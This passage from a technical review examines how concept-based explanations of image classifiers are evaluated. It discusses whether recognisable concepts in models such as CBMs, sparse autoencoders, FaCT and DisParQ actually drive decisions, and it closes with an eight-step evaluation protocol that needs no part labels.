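Alshami and colleagues tested the effect of the attribution method only on the Energy Pointing Game, which measures how much of an attribution map falls inside the labelled part. They ranked the six supervised models using each of three methods and calculated the correlations between the rankings.

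| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, even a correlation of 0.54 could be due to chance. The two versions of Grad-CAM agree best, as expected, since one contains the other. On CUB and Pascal-Part, Input × Gradient gives an essentially unrelated ranking.

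Semantic coherence and VPS use the same kind of map as input, so they may be just as sensitive. This matters most when the maps come from different methods. Alshami and colleagues used CFM's and SALF-CBM's own maps, but made the maps for the other three unsupervised models with a separate attribution method. Part of CFM's lead over DN-CBM could therefore come from better maps.

Maps also affect human judges. In the FaCT study, early-layer concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps gained an average of about 0.5 points when participants saw the maps. One background concept gained 3 points. The average gain is probably somewhat too high, because only about four people rated each version. Some concepts would have received low ratings by chance, and a second group would have rated them higher even without maps.

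### Coherent maps in the wrong place

A concept can have a high coherence score even if its map lies mostly outside the part it is named after. Suppose a model's map for "beak" always has 80% of its weight spread evenly over the whole bird and 20% on a background that differs in every photograph. If the bird's features are the same each time and the backgrounds are unrelated to them and to one another, the cosine between any two images is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. But if the beak covers 5% of the bird, only 4% of the map's weight is on the beak.

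The supervised bottleneck models seem to have this problem. Their semantic coherence was moderate, and the differences between models were small.

| Dataset | Original CBM | CEM | MCBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 50% | 51% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 51% |
| PartImageNet | 42% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Pascal-Part | 36% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 36% | 35% |

No random baseline was subtracted, so some of the coherence on CUB must come from every image showing a bird, and random maps might score almost as high.

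The models' Energy Pointing scores on PartImageNet ranged from 0.11 to 0.23. On average, a labelled part covers about 7% of the area of a training image that contains it, so all the models scored higher than a map spread evenly over the whole image, which would score about 0.07.

These maps score lower than maps that cover exactly the object would. A four-legged animal has four labelled parts, so if a map covers the animal evenly, the four parts' scores add up to 1 and average 0.25. PartImageNet has 40 parts across 11 kinds of object, so the average over all parts would be 11/40, or 0.275. It would be higher if some parts were hidden. The low scores therefore suggest that the maps either cover a larger area around the object, which Alshami and colleagues also consider possible, or concentrate on the wrong part.

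Coherence still contains some information about location. On each dataset, the model with the lowest coherence also had the lowest Energy Pointing score with Grad-CAM (MCBM on CUB and Pascal-Part, and the original CBM on PartImageNet). A map that includes less of the background would improve both scores. But the differences in coherence are often no larger than the variation between training runs, so coherence can't replace a test against the labelled part.

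### Controls with random networks and directions

If a score measures what a classifier has learned, an untrained network should score poorly. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights and looked at the three most important concepts for "chain saw". These concepts mainly grouped image crops by colour and looked very different from those of a trained network. They concluded that CRAFT passed the check, but they showed pictures for only one class and did not calculate a consistency score.

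Such a score might be higher than expected, because crops with similar colours often show similar things. For example, green crops from photographs of chain saws would mostly contain plants, and DINOv2's features for them could be quite similar. The C²-score's random baseline doesn't address this, since it uses random maps on the images and involves no classifier. Scoring an untrained network's concepts would show how much of a trained network's C²-score comes from simple regularities in the photographs.

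Random directions in the trained network's activation space would be a stricter control, because they change only the choice of concepts and leave what the network has learned intact. Doumanoglou and colleagues use this control to test influence on the output. They shift activations along a concept's direction and measure how the probability of a class changes. They then compute a score for the whole dataset between −1 and 1, where 0 means the concept has no consistent effect. They call the influence significant only if a statistical test distinguishes it from the effect of random directions. An equivalent test for coherence would check whether a concept's strongest images are more alike than those of a random direction.

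## Does a recognisable concept also drive the decision?

Researchers were already arguing in 2018 about whether the units that people can interpret are the ones a network needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on St Bernards and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then silenced units and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell.

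In a reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy for each class. Removing a single unit significantly reduced accuracy for particular classes, and the unit's selectivity helped to predict the reduction. The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over many classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy for the St Bernard class by 40 percentage points and leaves the other 999 ImageNet classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points.

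A selective unit may still be inconsistent, since it could respond only to St Bernards but to the head in one photograph and the legs in another. Still, the dispute showed that usefulness depends on the class, so a concept with a single consistency score can have a different usefulness score for every class.

### Useful concepts with no particular meaning

The always-active concepts in FaCT's early layers probably store the average activation, and deleting them makes accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest two reasons they form. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest concepts at each location in these layers, so it may keep selecting the same ones. It also has no constant terms that could store the average. When several trained autoencoders performed similarly, the researchers preferred those with fewer concepts active at more than 60% of locations.

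A concept that responds about equally to everything should have a C²-score near zero, because its regions would be little more alike than random ones. It can still decide many of the classifier's answers. For example, if it adds 1 to the "school bus" logit and 3 to the "lorry" logit of every image, it can change the answer from "school bus" to "lorry" whenever "school bus" would otherwise lead by less than 2.

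| Photograph | Other concepts (bus, lorry) | With the always-active concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 4, 0 | 5, 3: bus | 4, 0: bus |
| Lorry | 2, 1 | 3, 4: lorry | 2, 1: bus |

Deleting the concept lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, but its contribution is the same in both photographs, so it can't explain why the classifier gave them different answers. A large drop in accuracy after deletion shows that the classifier needs the concept, but not that the concept carries information about the image. Replacing the concept's strength with its average would leave both answers unchanged, showing that the classifier doesn't use the concept to tell the photographs apart.

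### Monosemantic concepts with a gradual fall in accuracy

CFM shows the opposite pattern. Its concepts are among the least polysemantic in CBM-Bench according to the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which measures whether a concept's strongest regions form separate groups. But its accuracy on CUB and PartImageNet falls only gradually as concepts are deleted. Alshami and colleagues conclude that CFM spreads the evidence for a class over more concepts.

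The number of active concepts doesn't explain the gradual fall in CFM's accuracy. On CUB, CFM has about 95 active concepts per image, compared with 256 for MSAE and 615 for DN-CBM, whose accuracy falls more sharply.

The order of deletion could partly explain CFM's shallower curve. CBM-Bench ranks concepts by their average effect on all images of a class, and a typical CFM concept is active in only about 1.5% of a dataset's images. Suppose a class has ten images. In one model, one broad concept decides all ten, so deleting it can reduce accuracy from 100% to 0. In another model, five narrow concepts decide two images each, so accuracy falls in five steps of 20 points. Each image's decision depends on one concept in both models, but only the first model has a steep curve. Ranking the concepts separately for each image would show whether CFM's individual decisions depend on many concepts.

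VPS is a poor predictor of the deletion curve's shape. MSAE has few polysemantic concepts and DN-CBM has many, but both lose accuracy quickly.

Alignment is no better a guide among the six supervised models in CBM-Bench. On CUB, CEM has the highest Energy Pointing score with Grad-CAM but loses accuracy most slowly in the deletion test. Across all six, the rank correlation between the Energy Pointing score and the deletion area (divided by starting accuracy) is 0.03. Without CEM it is −0.7, so models with higher Energy Pointing scores tend to lose accuracy faster. On Pascal-Part, the correlation for all six is 0.6, so models with higher scores tend to lose accuracy more slowly. Six models are too few to establish any of these relationships, and averages for whole models could hide a relationship at the level of individual concepts.

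### Detecting a concept and changing it

A good detector of a concept can also give a misleading answer about its use. Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish two directions for each concept. The encoding direction, s, is the one along which the network writes the concept into an activation. The decoding direction, w, is the one that reads the concept's strength back out. The two usually differ because activations also contain unrelated variation, d:

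activation = αs + βd

Here α is the strength of the concept and β is the amount of unrelated variation. For w to recover α correctly, it must be at right angles to d, and w · s must equal 1.

For example, let s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), which gives w = (1, −1). If α = 2 and β = 3, the activation is (5, 3), and its dot product with w is 5 − 3 = 2, the correct value of α. Now suppose the logit is the activation's second number, 3, so the classifier does not use the concept.

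| Edit | New activation | Reading of w | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Subtract 2s | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Subtract w | (4, 4) | 0 | 4 |

After either edit, the detector no longer detects the concept. Subtracting w also changes the logit, but only because it adds unrelated variation. An evaluator who removed the concept this way would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses it.

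Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore test a concept's influence along its encoding direction. In a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary vectors are the encoding directions, so setting a concept's strength to zero removes it along the right direction if the dictionary is accurate. Researchers are more likely to use the wrong direction when they train a linear classifier to detect a concept and then edit the activation with the classifier's weights.

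### Better-shaped concepts and worse reconstruction

A concept's map can also have holes for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Mencattini and colleagues trace fragmented concepts to the usual objective for training sparse autoencoders. With aᵢ for the activation of patch i, uᵢ for its concept strengths and V for the dictionary, a common form is

Σᵢ (‖aᵢ − uᵢVᵀ‖² + λ‖uᵢ‖₁)

The last term is the sum of the absolute strengths, weighted by λ, and keeps the number of active concepts low. Each patch has its own term in the sum, so shuffling an image's patches along with their strengths leaves the total unchanged. The objective therefore does not favour using the same concept for neighbouring patches of grass.

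Real activations do depend on their neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predicted its DINOv2 activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the strengths into two parts, uᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth part, sᵢ, describes what a patch shares with its surroundings, and the local part, rᵢ, describes details such as edges and small objects.

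For each patch, Spatial-SAE estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, using an attention mechanism to weight them. It subtracts what this part can reconstruct and encodes the remainder as the local part. Each part has its own share of the dictionary. Training adds a penalty for differences between neighbours in the smooth part,

Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum covers pairs of neighbouring patches and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. A related penalty encourages neighbours to differ in the local part while limiting its size.

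In a row of six patches, a concept might have strengths of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The concept appears in three patches in both patterns, so the sparsity penalty is the same. With weights of 1, the smoothness penalty is 1 for the connected pattern and 5 for the scattered one.

Mencattini and colleagues compared both kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2 features of ADE20K scenes. For each annotated class, they found the concept that detected it best. They then divided that concept's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by the F1 score of a linear classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, a common type of autoencoder, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. It measures whether patches in the same annotated region have more similar concept strengths than equally distant patches in different regions. Both measures also improved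 for the three other types tested, as did a language model's ratings of the concepts.

The improvement came with worse reconstruction. The ordinary autoencoder explained more of the variance in the activations, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues expected such a trade-off because the number of active concepts is limited. If wheels usually stand on roads, one "wheel and road" concept can replace two separate ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. On synthetic data with known concepts, one of the four types, JumpReLU, improved reconstruction in every comparison and concept recovery in nearly all of them.

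The experiments measured DINOv2's features, not class decisions, so they don't show whether the new concepts are more useful to a classifier. The lost detail might not matter for telling dogs from buses, but it could matter for telling apart two sparrows with different streaks on the breast. Feeding both reconstructions to the rest of a classifier would show which concepts are more useful to that classifier.

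### Recognisable concepts that affect the answer

DisParQ provides examples of concepts that are recognisable and also drive the decision. Pardyl and colleagues examined 25 images from five datasets, using a classifier trained on DisParQ's part-based descriptions of images. They removed one concept at a time, decoded the remaining description and measured how far the logit for the predicted class fell. Depending on the image, the four concepts with the largest effects accounted for 56% to 100% of the summed falls, and the largest alone for 17% to 52%. For a blue jay, the head and a wing accounted for 81%. Each concept also retrieved the same part in other images, often of other classes.

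These percentages describe how concentrated the effects are, but not how large. If only four concepts had a positive effect and they lowered a logit of 20 by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their share would still be 100%. A high share is also easier to reach when there are few concepts. DisParQ uses at most 16 per image, so if eight of them had equal positive effects, any four would account for 50%.

Removing a concept also removes its attribute, the code that describes what the part looks like. If removing a mallard's head lowers the score, the classifier may have relied on the head being green rather than on the presence of a head. Pardyl and colleagues warn that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

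### Four combinations

Consistency and usefulness vary by degree, but splitting each into high and low gives four cases. A concept's usefulness depends on the class, so the same concept can fall under different cases for different classes.

| Consistent | Used | Example | What an evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A blue jay's head in DisParQ | The concept can appear by name in an explanation of this class. |
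| Yes | No | Asphalt in photographs of police vans | The concept describes the images but does not explain the class score. |
| No | Yes | FaCT's always-active concepts (probably) | An explanation without the concept is incomplete, but a simple name for it would be misleading. |
| No | No | A typical random direction | The concept can be left out, provided the evaluator reports how many such concepts there are. |

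A consistent and useful concept may still be a bad reason for a decision. For example, the classifier's reliance on basketball players' jerseys is easy to see because jerseys are easy to recognise.

A consistent concept that appears unused needs a further test, because the classifier may be able to use another concept instead, such as fur instead of a dog's head. The concept may also matter for a different class.

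A useful concept may appear inconsistent because the judge missed what its images have in common, such as the colour yellow in images of buses and lemons. If the concept really does mix unrelated things, such as wheels and parrots, a larger dictionary may separate them.

### A test protocol without part labels

An evaluator can measure both properties without part labels. The following protocol starts with fidelity, because the other scores mean little if the dictionary changes the classifier's answers.

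1. Divide the images into three sets. Fit the dictionary on one, use another to set thresholds and rank concepts, and calculate the final scores on the third. Rank concepts by their effect on the class the classifier predicts. Ranking by the correct class, as CBM-Bench does, can reveal the answer.

2. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the classifier. Report the change in accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new class probabilities. As a control, do the same with random concept vectors, using the same dictionary size and number of active concepts. If many predictions change, improve the dictionary before continuing.

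3. Count how often each concept is active. Report the number that are never active and the share of each logit that comes from those that are always active. Keep the always-active concepts in place during deletion tests.

4. Measure usefulness for each class. Set one concept at a time to its average strength and record the change in the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up. Compare this with equally large shifts along random directions. Then remove groups of concepts that often occur together, to find substitutes. For deletion curves, rank the concepts separately for each image as well as for the whole class.

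5. Measure consistency with the C²-score and VPS. Include the most useful concepts and a random sample of the rest, since a sample of useful concepts alone can't show how the two properties are related. Use images with weak activations as well as strong ones. The controls are random maps on the same images, a second judging network such as OpenCLIP, and concepts from an untrained copy of the classifier.

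6. Combine the results. Report the rank correlation between consistency and usefulness, and the share of the total effect on each class that comes from consistent concepts. For example, removing four concepts might reduce the gap for "school bus" by 5, 3, 1 and 1. If only the concepts with effects of 3 and 1 are consistent, they account for 40% of the total, even if 90% of the whole dictionary is consistent.

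7. Train the dictionary again and repeat the tests. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT dictionaries with different sparsity settings, the similarity was 0.76 in an early layer of a DenseNet-121 and 0.70 in a late one, where 1 would mean identical concepts. A conclusion about a single concept may therefore not survive retraining.

8. Show people the concepts with high usefulness and low consistency, since these are the ones for which an error by the judging network matters most. The intruder test from the CRAFT study needs no part labels. If people reliably find the intruder, the concept is probably recognisable despite its low score.
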